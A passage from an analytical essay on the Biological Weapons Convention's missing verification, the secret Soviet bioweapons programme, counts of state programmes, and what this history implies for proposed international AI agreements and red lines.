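It is unclear what, if anything, the US government has since done to build such a system. In March 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley) described proposals to use AI for detecting weapons programmes or verifying the treaty as "largely untested" and in some cases politically contentious. Governments had not yet used AI tools even for the much simpler job of preparing and checking their reports under the treaty.

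The working group held its next-to-last session in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, but continued disagreement over controls on the transfer of materials and equipment. The group had five days of negotiation left to finish its report. Even if it succeeds, agreement on a body that reviews science would be far from agreement on inspectors.

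AI could well have improved Western intelligence analysis in the 1980s. Analysts were already reading Soviet journals for signs of genetic engineering, and a computer could have read more of them and compared them with satellite pictures and trade records. But the fermenters at Stepnogorsk were indoors, and Soviet censors decided what scientists could publish. Software would have lacked the same evidence the analysts did, though it might have produced a better list of places to visit. Smithson similarly judges that even if the system in the American proposal proves useful, the treaty will still need inspections to provide concrete evidence.

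### How cheats fared under treaties with verification

Governments have also broken treaties that had inspectors, and three cases help to show what the BWC was missing.

Iraq belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the uranium it had declared. During the 1980s Iraq also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the nuclear complex they were visiting. In practice the inspectors went only to the buildings Iraq had declared. The outside world learned the extent of the programme after the 1991 war, when inspectors with much wider powers searched the country. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it.

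Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversaw their removal and destruction. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In 2017 sarin killed people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the organisation held the Syrian government responsible.

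The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its very thorough inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun flight tests of a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. They made the accusation public in 2014, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied that the missile had a forbidden range.

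| Case | What inspectors could check | How the violation came to light | What verification achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Declared material and buildings | Searches after a lost war | Kept track of declared uranium |
| Syria, chemical | Mainly declared stocks and sites | Gaps in the declaration, then new attacks | Removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals |
| Russia, missiles | Declared missile sites, until 2001 | American intelligence | Destruction of 2,692 missiles by both sides |
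| Soviet Union, biological | Nothing | A defector | No verification |

Verification did not prevent cheating in any of these cases. It did limit the scale of the cheating in Syria, which hid part of its arsenal but surrendered 1,300 tonnes. It probably also had an effect in Iraq, though a smaller one. Because inspectors were counting its reactor fuel, Iraq could not secretly use that fuel for a bomb, and it spent years on expensive ways of enriching its own uranium. The INF case is weak evidence on whether inspections deter cheating, because the missile tests began after the inspections had stopped.

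There is less evidence that verification sped up detection. Iraq's enrichment programme stayed largely hidden for most of a decade, and its discovery depended on a war. In Syria, inspectors noticed problems early, partly because they had a declaration to check. The Soviet biological programme had no declaration, so sceptical analysts had no official account to check for errors.

A list of known violations also leaves out governments that considered cheating and decided against it because of the inspectors. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews verification under three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that states successfully managed the difficulties. This is a fair reading of the nuclear record as a whole, despite Iraq. But much of that success depended on material that inspectors could count and missiles that satellites could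 detect, and BWC inspectors would have had neither advantage.

### What inspectors might have done in the Soviet Union

If the BWC had allowed inspectors to visit only declared sites, they would probably have missed most of the Soviet programme for years. The Soviet government would have declared some vaccine plants and left out the military institutes. Iraq's nuclear programme is a similar case, and Iraq had far fewer places to hide things.

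A right to visit undeclared sites at short notice would have been much more dangerous to Biopreparat. Its plants were supposed to be civilian, so Soviet officials could not easily have refused access on grounds of military secrecy, and they would have had difficulty explaining the hardened buildings. They would most likely have moved as much of the incriminating work to military bases as there was room for. The remaining programme would still have been serious, but it would have had more difficulty drawing on civilian scientists and keeping large factories in reserve. Such inspections might therefore have made the programme smaller without ending it.

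Inspectors' best chance of catching the violation would have come after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson's team traced the anthrax to Compound 19 more than thirteen years later. Inspectors with a right to enter the city in the spring of 1980 could have done the same work while memories were fresh, and would have had a good chance of disproving the story that tainted meat caused the outbreak. Moscow could then have said that the spores came from vaccine research, and it might have refused to let inspectors into Compound 19 to check.

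A Soviet refusal to admit inspectors would also have been evidence of a sort. In 1980 the Soviet government could turn away questions about Sverdlovsk without breaking any rule on access, and scientists as careful as Meselson could reasonably doubt the American accusation. If the treaty had required inspections, refusing them would have been a violation that other governments could see without trusting the CIA. Western governments might then have had a case strong enough to act on about nine years before Pasechnik defected.

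## How many states sought biological weapons before and after the treaty

The British officials who proposed the treaty wanted it mainly to keep poorer states from acquiring a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. By that standard, the Soviet violation matters less than what other governments did. If the norm against biological weapons worked, fewer governments should have sought them after 1972 than before. Nobody has an exact count for either period, because governments hide their programmes and accuse each other on weak evidence.

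### The published counts

Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900 (*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, October 2025). Seven states had one between the world wars. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, a few years after the treaty took effect. NTI looked at 44 states and concluded that 18 probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one.

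Counts also depend on what qualifies as a programme. The US State Department (2025) includes only efforts approved by a country's leadership. That would exclude the offensive work the SS carried out in Nazi Germany against Hitler's explicit orders.

The table lists 18 of the best-known cases. Several of the early starting dates come from the A.T. Still University timeline, and those for Iraq and South Africa come from the University of Bradford. Most of the other information comes from Cross and Carus and from the State Department. "Established" means the state admitted the programme or outsiders have studied its records, sites or former staff. "Assessed" means the case is based on an American intelligence judgement, and "reported" means it is based on unconfirmed public accounts.

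| State | Years | Treaty status | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | First World War, some work in the Second | Before the treaty | Established | Ended by defeat |
| France | 1922–28, 1934–40, resumed after 1945 | Before the treaty | Established | Ended by the late 1960s |
| Japan | 1932–45 | Before the treaty | Established | Ended by defeat |
| Italy | From 1934 | Before the treaty | Established, few details | Ended before 1970 |
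| Poland | 1930s | Before the treaty | Established, few details | Ended before 1970 |
| Canada | From 1938 | Before the treaty | Established | Ended before 1970 |
| Britain | From the Second World War | Before the treaty | Established | Ended by the late 1960s |
| United States | Second World War to 1969 | Party 1975 | Established | Renounced |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | From 1928 | Party 1975 | Established to 1992, assessed since | Continues, on the US view |
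| China | 1950s to at least the late 1980s | Party 1984 | Assessed | Unclear whether eliminated |
| North Korea | From the 1960s or earlier | Party 1987 | Assessed | Continues, on the US view |
| Egypt | Unclear, probably from before 1972 | Signed, never ratified | Claimed by Egypt, details unconfirmed | No reliable reports this century |
| Israel | Unclear, probably from before 1972 | Never signed | Reported | No reliable reports this century |
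| Iraq | 1974 or 1975 to 1991 | Signed 1972, party 1991 | Established | Ended after military defeat |
| Rhodesia | Late 1970s | Not a party | Established | Ended with the regime |
| South Africa | 1981–95 | Party 1975 | Established | Ended with the regime |
| Taiwan | 1970s and 1980s | Ratified 1973 | Reported | Unknown |
| Iran | Unclear | Party 1973 | Assessed, as to intention | Unresolved |

The A.T. Still timeline lists French work on biological weapons as ending in 1940. But Cross and Carus say France gave up biological weapons to rely on nuclear ones, which it did not have until 1960, so France must have resumed work after the war.

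Nine of the established programmes began before the treaty and three began after it. This drop is weaker evidence of the norm's success than it appears, because every Western programme had ended by the end of the 1960s. The treaty cannot have caused those endings, although it may have helped to make them permanent.

South Africa is the clearest case of a party that started a biological weapons programme from nothing while bound by the treaty. In 1981, six years after joining, it set up Project Coast under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. Like the Soviet programme, Project Coast worked partly through front companies, but it was tiny by comparison and, according to the University of Bradford, concentrated on poisons for assassinating enemies of the state at home and abroad. Cross and Carus add that South Africa and Rhodesia both used biological agents against guerrillas, and that such attacks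 usually went undetected. Most of what the public knows about Project Coast came out in 1998, after apartheid had ended, when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on it.

Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it when its programme began, and Rhodesia, which no other government recognised, was not a party. South Africa was therefore the only full party among the three newcomers. Cross and Carus attribute the end of all three programmes largely to regime change. That explanation does not fit Iraq well, since Saddam Hussein destroyed his weapons in 1991 and ruled until 2003. But no published evidence suggests that any of the three governments stopped because of the treaty.

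### Why the American list grew

By the end of the 1980s, American officials told Congress that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons, many more than they had reported when the treaty was signed. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, put the number of new entrants at half a dozen or more and concluded that the achievement of the 1970s had been partly reversed.

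Some of the increase was real, as the Iraqi and South African programmes show, but some came from closer scrutiny and more reporting. The US administration first sent Congress a formal report on Soviet violations in January 1984. American officials first raised questions about China in their compliance reports in 1993, although American analysts now date China's programme to the early 1950s. A graph of accusations would therefore first include China in the 1990s, when its programme may already have ended. The war between Iran and Iraq, in which Iraq used chemical weapons, probably also made officials more alert to biological ones.

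The same thing happened more recently. The 2018 edition of the State Department's report covered only Russia under the biological treaty, and the 2019 edition added profiles of other countries, according to *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), a summary of the changes by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The added profiles are not evidence of a wave of new programmes in 2018.

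There is no agreed count of failed accusations. The evidence establishes programmes in only four of the ten states that the table lists as having known or suspected programmes after 1975: the Soviet Union, Iraq, Rhodesia and South Africa. The other six cases have not been publicly proved. American officials have also retreated from some charges. In 2002 John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, accused Cuba of offensive biological research, and two years later the intelligence agencies scaled the claim back. The charge that Iraq had an active programme in 2002 was wrong. US government assessments of Israel contradict one another, according to NTI's *Israel Biological Overview*.

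However, an unproved programme may still have existed. Anyone who drew up this table in 1988 by the same standard would have had to list the Soviet programme as merely assessed.

### What Washington says now

The State Department's April 2025 report names four countries, but it does not accuse them all of the same thing.

It says that Russia has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty. It also says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. The public evidence is mostly about concealment and construction. In its annual declarations to the other parties, Russia says it has "nothing new to declare" and has never disclosed its military sites. It is also spending millions of dollars to renovate the virology institute at Sergiev Posad.

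According to the report, North Korea also has an offensive programme, is in violation of the treaty, and can genetically engineer germs and probably spread them with sprayers or poison pens.

The finding on Iran is weaker. The US government believes Iran has not given up its intention to do offensive research and could turn legitimate work to weapons if its leaders ordered it. It is "unknown" whether Iran's leaders have told anyone to keep that option open. In the same report, the US government objects to China's military research on toxins and says there is no information showing that China ever destroyed what its old programme made.

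These conclusions come from one government, which has many disputes with all four states and publishes little of its evidence. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russian denials on this subject are worth very little, but independent analysts have complained too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised another edition for offering little evidence. The American wording has also hardened. *Biological Weapons* (Carus, August 2018) said that the United States was then unable to confirm that past programmes had ended, and that no public report showed any country maintaining a large one. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have since obtained new evidence or reinterpreted what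 they already had.

If all four accusations are right, the number of active programmes is still less than half the peak of the late 1970s.

### The programmes nobody found

That comparison is reliable only if outsiders have found most programmes. Carus warns that most were small and that outsiders learned of many only after they had ended. Cross and Carus say that most had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

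If outsiders eventually discover a fraction *d* of secret programmes and know of *n* programmes, the true number is about *n/d*. The table applies this estimate to the three established programmes that began after 1972.

| Share ever discovered (*d*) | Estimated new programmes since 1972 (3/*d*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 33% | 9 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 10% | 30 |

Nine established programmes began between 1915 and 1971, and three began in the period of about the same length since then. If outsiders have found every early programme but only a third of the later ones, there was no decline. If they have found only a fifth of the later ones, more programmes began after the treaty than before it. Adding the doubtful cases gives thirteen programmes before the treaty and five after it, in which case there was no decline if outsiders have found about 38% of the later ones.

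If outsiders missed the same share of programmes in both periods, the early total would still be three times the later one. The conclusion therefore depends on whether programmes became harder to find, and they probably did. Defeat exposed the German and Japanese programmes, the Western democracies eventually released many of their own records, and after 1975 parties to the treaty had a legal as well as a military reason to hide their work. But far more states could have tried in the later period. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and has 193 today, so even nine new programmes would mean that a smaller share of governments had started one.

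The formula also treats all programmes as equally easy to find, but a plan to keep seven or eight factories ready for war is much harder to hide than a few rooms where a security service makes poisons. The undiscovered programmes are therefore likely to be small. The record is consistent with a dozen unknown poison laboratories since 1972, but an undiscovered programme on the scale of Biopreparat is much less likely.

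### Rival explanations for the low numbers

Suppose that the decline is real. The norm would still have to share the credit with several other causes.

Cross and Carus think the main restraint is that biological weapons are not much use. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War are the only large-scale use on record, and they reason that governments would have used these weapons more often if they were useful. States readily ban weapons they don't want. They add that the number of programmes has not risen even though the norm against the weapons has come under strain in recent years, so the norm cannot be the chief restraint.

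Both arguments are weaker than they look. Governments may have refrained from using the weapons because of the taboo, in which case the rarity of use is not evidence that the taboo was unimportant. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies mostly cannot detect small covert programmes. If so, a recent increase would not have shown up yet.

Nuclear deterrence explains restraint well in some cases. Britain, France and the United States all chose to rely on nuclear weapons, and several other countries that once had biological programmes, such as Canada and Italy, came under American protection. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and expanded its biological programme anyway. Deterrence also doesn't explain the restraint of the many states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The British expected biological weapons to tempt such states,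 but Cross and Carus report that studies of proliferation do not support the idea that states seeking nuclear weapons turn to biological ones as a stopgap. If they are right, a rush to acquire biological weapons was never very likely, even without the treaty.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is unlikely to explain a decline after 1972. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) notes that it essentially prohibited first use. The Protocol may have helped to prevent the use of biological weapons, but states were still free to build them, and the Soviet, Japanese, Italian and Canadian programmes all started after it was signed.

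Cost is harder to separate from usefulness. A small programme is cheap, and Iraq needed a staff of about 500 to fill bombs and warheads. But only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread germs over large areas, and both spent decades on it. A poor state could afford a weapon that might not work, or spend much more on one that might. Many governments would reject both options even without a treaty.

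### What could tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence that the treaty restrained states would be a government that gave up a programme and cited the treaty as its reason. NTI finds that most states with past programmes had abandoned them by the time they joined. This could be because the treaty persuaded them or because only states that had already lost interest were willing to sign. The United States had already lost interest when it signed.

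Boris Yeltsin's decree of April 1992 is the one prominent decree that does cite the treaty. It forbade biological programmes "in breach of the Convention". The US government says the work continued anyway. Still, outsiders could hold Russia to the treaty. Leitenberg reports that Congress barred American money for destroying Russian strategic weapons unless the president certified that Russia was committed to moving towards compliance with all its arms control agreements. Without the treaty, a biological programme would not have breached any agreement, and Russia could have kept it without risking that money.

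Secrecy is also evidence that states feel a norm against biological weapons, though not that the treaty created it. Carus observes that governments kept all these programmes highly secret even before 1972, and he takes this as a sign of an older taboo. Governments also had practical reasons for secrecy, since surprise matters in war and covert attacks depend on concealment. The Soviet Union's elaborate concealment therefore shows that its leaders expected exposure to have bad consequences for them, but not how much the treaty contributed to those consequences.

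Only the United States and Egypt have publicly acknowledged a biological weapons capability while they had one. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has tested nuclear weapons openly, yet it remains a party to the biological treaty and declared in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to report. Even a government with so little regard for international opinion prefers to deny having biological weapons.

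The norm against biological weapons and their low military value are not entirely separate, because the weapons are worth so little partly because they are forbidden. A state cannot deter others with a weapon it cannot admit to having, and Cross and Carus say the near-universal ban makes such an admission untenable. The treaty may have done more to reduce the weapons' value than to persuade anyone that they are wrong. If so, it would have restrained governments that wanted a cheap deterrent more than those that wanted a weapon for surprise attack or secret murder. The cases of the Soviet Union, Rhodesia and South Africa roughly fit this pattern.

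The best test would be the records of the three states that, according to NTI, considered a programme and went no further. Evidence that officials worried about the treaty would support Meselson's account of restraint, while complaints from generals that germs were unreliable would favour the sceptics. Until somebody publishes such records, the most defensible view is that states held back mainly because biological weapons had little military value, and that the norm made the weapons less attractive still.

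### Could new science revive demand?

Cross and Carus think advances in biology are unlikely to lead more states to seek biological weapons, even if the weapons' low value has been the main restraint. They reject the assumption that governments acquire whatever technology makes possible, noting that decades of rapid progress in the life sciences have brought no matching rise in known state programmes. A useful weapon still needs an organisation, money, experienced staff and repeated physical testing. After COVID-19, governments also have good reason to fear that a contagious germ would spread back to their own populations. Cross and Carus expect any future use to be small and deniable, such as assassination, sabotage or attacks on crops. In 2025 they wrote that the effect of artificial intelligence on the threat, particularly from people with limited skills, was "untested and unproven".

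The Soviet case complicates their argument, because the mere promise of genetic engineering helped a struggling programme win a huge expansion. Cross and Carus describe scientific advisers in several countries who promoted programmes with only a vague idea of how anyone would use the weapons. A new technology could therefore revive demand for biological weapons without making them any more useful in war.

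### What became of the Soviet expertise

When the Soviet Union collapsed, tens of thousands of people who had worked in its programme were suddenly short of money. Domaradskij offered his services to the Chinese embassy, which shows that the danger of their skills spreading abroad was real. Yet Leitenberg concludes that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place" from the Soviet programme.

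Conversion aid probably helped, though he does not credit it with this result directly. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities to civilian work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which they founded with Japan and Russia, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, which gave them less reason to emigrate. Foreigners who paid for a laboratory could also expect to visit it. The formal inspections of the same years ended in deadlock, but Leitenberg writes that these visits gave assurance that the converted sites were doing legitimate work.

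But the "apparently" in his conclusion matters, because a few scientists advising a small foreign programme would be about as hard to detect as the programme itself. The absence of known proliferation is also some evidence that demand was weak. A government that did not want biological weapons had no use for Soviet experts, and one that did would have found that most of them knew only their own part of the work because of the secrecy inside the programme.

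Conversion aid did not reach the main military institutes, which stayed closed to outsiders. If the State Department is right, the most important expertise stayed in Russia, and the army has been building on it ever since.

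## How the case is argued in the debate over AI agreements

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety and its partners released the call as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They also posted it, with a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

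In the LessWrong version of *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC as evidence that such an agreement is possible. Governments had negotiated both "at the height of the Cold War", and the organisers said this proved that rivals can cooperate despite distrust. A reader replied that the BWC was a bad example because the Soviet Union had broken it on an enormous scale.

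### The exchange over the Red Lines call

The reader quoted a blog post without naming its author, and added that the objection held only if the post was right. According to the post, the two superpowers simply promised not to develop biological weapons, and the Soviet Union began massively expanding its secret programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon, who expected to answer any germ attack with nuclear weapons, privately called the convention a "jackass treaty".

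Most of this fits the historical evidence, but the date of the expansion is probably wrong. Leitenberg places the decision at the end of 1971, some months before the signing. The order matters because the blog post implies that the lack of inspections in the treaty gave Moscow an opportunity to expand, which it then took. If Soviet leaders had already decided to expand, inspections would have had to make them reverse that decision, which is harder than discouraging them from making it.

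The blog post also reports how some former Soviet biologists explained the breach. Intelligence officers had implied to them that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise have no point. This matches the KGB briefings that other scientists remembered. The biologists' account is weak evidence of why the leadership broke the treaty, because scientists at that level did not make the decision. But it does suggest that leaving out inspections did harm even before anyone cheated, by giving suspicious officials a reason to think the other side had never meant to comply.

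One of the organisers replied that they had known about this problem and had mentioned enforcement and verification in the text for that reason. The organiser thought it would already help a great deal to have a body that could inspect AI companies, as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, and promised to see whether the FAQ could include a caveat.

By mid-2026 the organisers had revised the FAQ on the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (the French title of the call), but the sentence about the BWC was the same and there was still no mention of the Soviet breach. They had added a new sentence after it. The Chemical Weapons Convention "went further", they wrote, because it created a verification body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Readers who know the history may take this as a hint that the BWC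 lacked something. Everyone else will come away thinking that the BWC was a success. ("Declared" is also an important word here, as Syria showed by declaring only part of its arsenal.)

The organiser's reply is a good defence of the call, which does ask for verification, but the BWC is still a weak example. It shows only that rivals can agree on a text, not that they will keep to it, since the Soviet Union did not. Also, 1972 was not quite the height of the Cold War, as Brezhnev was trying to improve relations with Washington at the time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not a much better example of rivals restraining themselves, because under it both superpowers kept their nuclear weapons while other countries agreed not to acquire any.

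The BWC can support stronger arguments for AI agreements. The British wanted it mainly to discourage poorer states from acquiring biological weapons, and it may have done so even while Moscow cheated. That would be a precedent for an AI agreement to stop dangerous systems from spreading, though not for one that slows down the leading powers. The BWC was also meant to lead to better agreements. Leitenberg notes that its Article IX committed the parties to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and they eventually produced a treaty with inspectors. But this took more than two decades, and the BWC itself never gained inspectors.

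Verification also requires something definite to check, and the campaign does not endorse any specific red lines. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser, defended this on LessWrong against a critic who thought the central question was where the lines should be. Segerie pointed to the examples in the FAQ, one of which would prohibit AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another reader observed that AI companies already use AI in much of their research, and that a person who merely rubber-stamped its decisions might not slow it down much. Inspectors would have had similar trouble applying the BWC's purpose test.

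### Does the breach prove that verification is essential?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws the same lesson as the Red Lines organiser and supports it by comparing five case studies: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar Arrangement (a voluntary group that coordinates export controls) and the BWC. Its first conclusion is that "verification mechanisms are essential", and the Soviet programme is its main example of what happens without them.

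But they also describe non-compliance, or accusations of it, in the other four cases, three of which had inspectors. Iran worked secretly on a nuclear programme while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed the work in 2002. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the ban. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022. If the Soviet breach counts against treaties without verification, these cases should count against treaties with it.

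The better argument for verification is that it can turn an accusation into a finding that other countries accept. After the opposition group accused Iran, IAEA inspectors went in and confirmed that it was in breach. Their findings led to UN sanctions and, in 2015, to an agreement that limited the Iranian programme. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Western governments also had an accusation, but they had no way to produce such a finding.

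New START shows another advantage of inspections. Refusing inspectors was itself a breach of the treaty, so the State Department could formally accuse Russia of non-compliance about five months after inspections stopped, without proving that Russia had too many warheads. Washington raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk within a year of the outbreak, but scientists such as Meselson still doubted the charge nearly a decade later.

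These cases support a narrower conclusion, that verification helps governments establish a violation and respond to it. Wasil and colleagues come close to this in the body of their paper, where they call verification essential "to assess compliance". In their summary they go further and say the lack of verification undermined the BWC's effectiveness. That may be true, but it assumes inspectors would have stopped or at least reduced the Soviet programme, which the history leaves in doubt.

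Iran is also an awkward model for AI because it had no veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union did, and so do the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement. Wasil and colleagues recognise this problem and note that Russian vetoes protected Syria. An inspectorate that could only report to the Security Council would therefore be much weaker against Washington or Beijing than against Tehran. The Iran deal also shows that an agreement can collapse without anyone cheating. Iran kept complying for a while after the United States left in 2018, as the IAEA confirmed, and then began to reduce its compliance.

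Wasil and colleagues make some mistakes about the Soviet programme. They repeat the disputed claim that the Soviets prepared germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. They give Biopreparat more than 50,000 staff, a figure that fits the whole programme better. They also attribute the protocol that Washington rejected in 2001 to the VEREX experts, who had finished their work in 1993 without drafting one. The missile claim matters most because it makes secret cheating look more rewarding than the evidence shows.

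They also quote the American negotiator Donald Mahley, who complained that the protocol would have let a cheat hide its work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". His complaint is about weak verification, so it supports an AI agreement whose inspectors can visit undeclared sites as well as declared ones.

### An AI limit that relies on reputation

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute, or processing power, used to train an AI system. The paper is about how such an agreement should end. Finke proposes a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the cap. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave with four months' notice.

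Some proposals would let each party switch off the others' AI hardware if they cheated. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that no party has this power, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Soviet case is a serious warning about relying on reputation. The Soviet Union suffered little for its breach before Pasechnik defected, and even after he did, Britain and the United States protected Gorbachev's reputation by complaining to him in private.

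Finke discusses the BWC as a precedent for how treaties end. Its parties may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events require it, but none has. Finke adds that the United States and Russia have accused each other of violating the treaty, and that Yeltsin admitted a violation.

Together, these facts are a problem for one of Finke's own arguments, that governments are more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little sovereignty. That argument is one reason to let them withdraw. The Soviet Union could easily have withdrawn, but it chose to stay and cheat. Leaving would have announced its intentions and might have led other countries to leave too, while staying let it benefit from their restraint as it built its own arsenal. A withdrawal clause is useful for a government that openly changes its mind, but it does not stop a government from cheating if it wants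 its rivals to remain bound.

The four months' notice has the same limitation, since a government that cheats gives no notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining parties would have time to react to a new competitor.

Finke ranks verifiability third of four criteria for judging the conditions for relaxing the cap, such as proof that AI has become safer. Accuracy and the preservation of sovereignty rank higher. This does not show that Finke has ignored the Soviet lesson, because the ranking does not apply to ways of checking the cap itself, for which Finke refers to other work.

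### The argument that agreements are premature

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers calls for international AI agreements "premature". Writing for the center after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, he argues that governments must first share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and then agree that they need to act. He thinks that China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, that nobody understands AI well enough to write limits that will last, and that verification would be difficult.

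The BWC gives his first condition some support. In 1971 Washington thought biological weapons were almost useless and Moscow was about to spend far more on them, yet both accepted the same text. So governments can sign a treaty without agreeing about the danger it covers, though they may need to agree about that danger before they will comply.

Lewis refers to Russian stockpiles but does not mention the Soviet breach, which would have supported his argument. He warns that China may enter negotiations just to slow the United States down, and cites China's past proposals for limits on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own. The Soviet signature on the BWC is a more striking case of bad faith, although it did the United States very little harm.

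But the breach also weakens the case for the alternatives that Lewis suggests. One is a promise by the leaders of the United States, China and Russia not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. Without verification, that would repeat a promise the three countries have already made under the BWC, which Moscow broke. The other, also one of his preferences, is to amend existing agreements, most obviously the BWC, whose members have been trying to agree on verification since the 1990s. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more hopeful, and called Trump's promise of an AI verification system for the BWC "a meaningful opportunity".

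Lewis has a stronger argument when he doubts that limits on AI would last. Finke would make the limit temporary and have a new organisation propose conditions for relaxing it, which the parties would then have to accept. This would not satisfy Lewis on verification, but governments could start before they knew exactly where the danger was. Whether they should depends partly on how much harm waiting would do, which Lewis does not try to estimate.

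Japan used biological weapons in China, and Rhodesia and South Africa used them against guerrillas. The claim that nobody has used them apart from a couple of attacks in a salad bar and a subway is therefore wrong, but these cases do not refute the accompanying argument that they are hard to use well.

### The inevitability argument

A more radical conclusion is that restraint is pointless whatever the treaty says. The argument has three steps:

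1. Rivals will cheat on any limit on a capability worth having.
2. Others will not see the cheating in time to respond.
3. Caution by one side therefore buys no safety.

Several of the writers discussed so far make part of the argument from the Soviet case, but none makes all of it, and most want an agreement of some kind. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI helped to host, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues write that states are unlikely to limit their own capabilities without guarantees that their adversaries will do the same. As evidence, they cite a French defence ethics committee that advised continuing research on autonomous weapons, partly to counter enemies who might build them. They recommend starting with smaller steps that build trust, and do not conclude that restraint is useless.

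Finke describes a similar trap among AI companies, which want to slow down, or claim to, but fear that others would overtake them. Finke treats this as a reason for a joint international project and does not connect it with the Soviet Union.

| Step | Who says something close to it | Do they cite the Soviet breach? | What the Soviet case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will cheat | The blog post quoted on LessWrong | Yes | One superpower cheated and the other complied |
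| Others will not see it in time | Wasil and colleagues, of treaties without verification | Yes | Proof took 14½ years, though suspicion came much sooner |
| Caution by one side buys no safety | Finke, in describing the companies' fears | No | The American renunciation did not stop Moscow, but it cost Washington little |

The Soviet case is good evidence that a rival may cheat, but not that it will. Only a few governments are known to have run biological weapons programmes while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States gave up its weapons without any guarantee from Moscow, though Shoker and colleagues are right that this is unusual.

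The case also shows that a very large violation can stay hidden for years. The danger of such a delay depends on what the violator can do in the meantime. The Soviet Union had 14½ years and gained almost nothing. Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a lead of that size is decisive, even a short delay in detection could be dangerous, and the second step would be much more plausible for AI than it was for biological weapons.

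The conclusion is the part of the argument that history supports least. The United States showed restraint and the Soviet Union cheated, but the United States came to no known harm, largely because it still had nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks restraint would be useless with AI has to show that a secret lead in AI would be worth much more than a secret stock of anthrax. That may well be true, but the Soviet programme is not evidence for it.

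Caution can also protect a country from its own mistakes. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and by then the United States no longer had a weapons plant that could have had the same accident. An accident with advanced AI might not stay in one country, and Finke assumes that it would put all of humanity at risk. Even then, one side's caution could lower the risk. Suppose that two developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. The chance that at least one does is 19 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent if one developer stops.

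The numbers are invented, and different ones would support the pessimists' case. If the cautious developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster and the reckless one a 20 per cent chance, the combined risk is 20.8 per cent, and it falls only to 20 per cent if the cautious one stops. Stopping could make matters worse if it left the reckless developer free to dominate everyone else. The inevitability argument is therefore strongest when the side considering restraint is already the careful one. Most developers probably believe they are the careful one, which is a reason to be suspicious when they use the argument.

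### The pledges of September 2026

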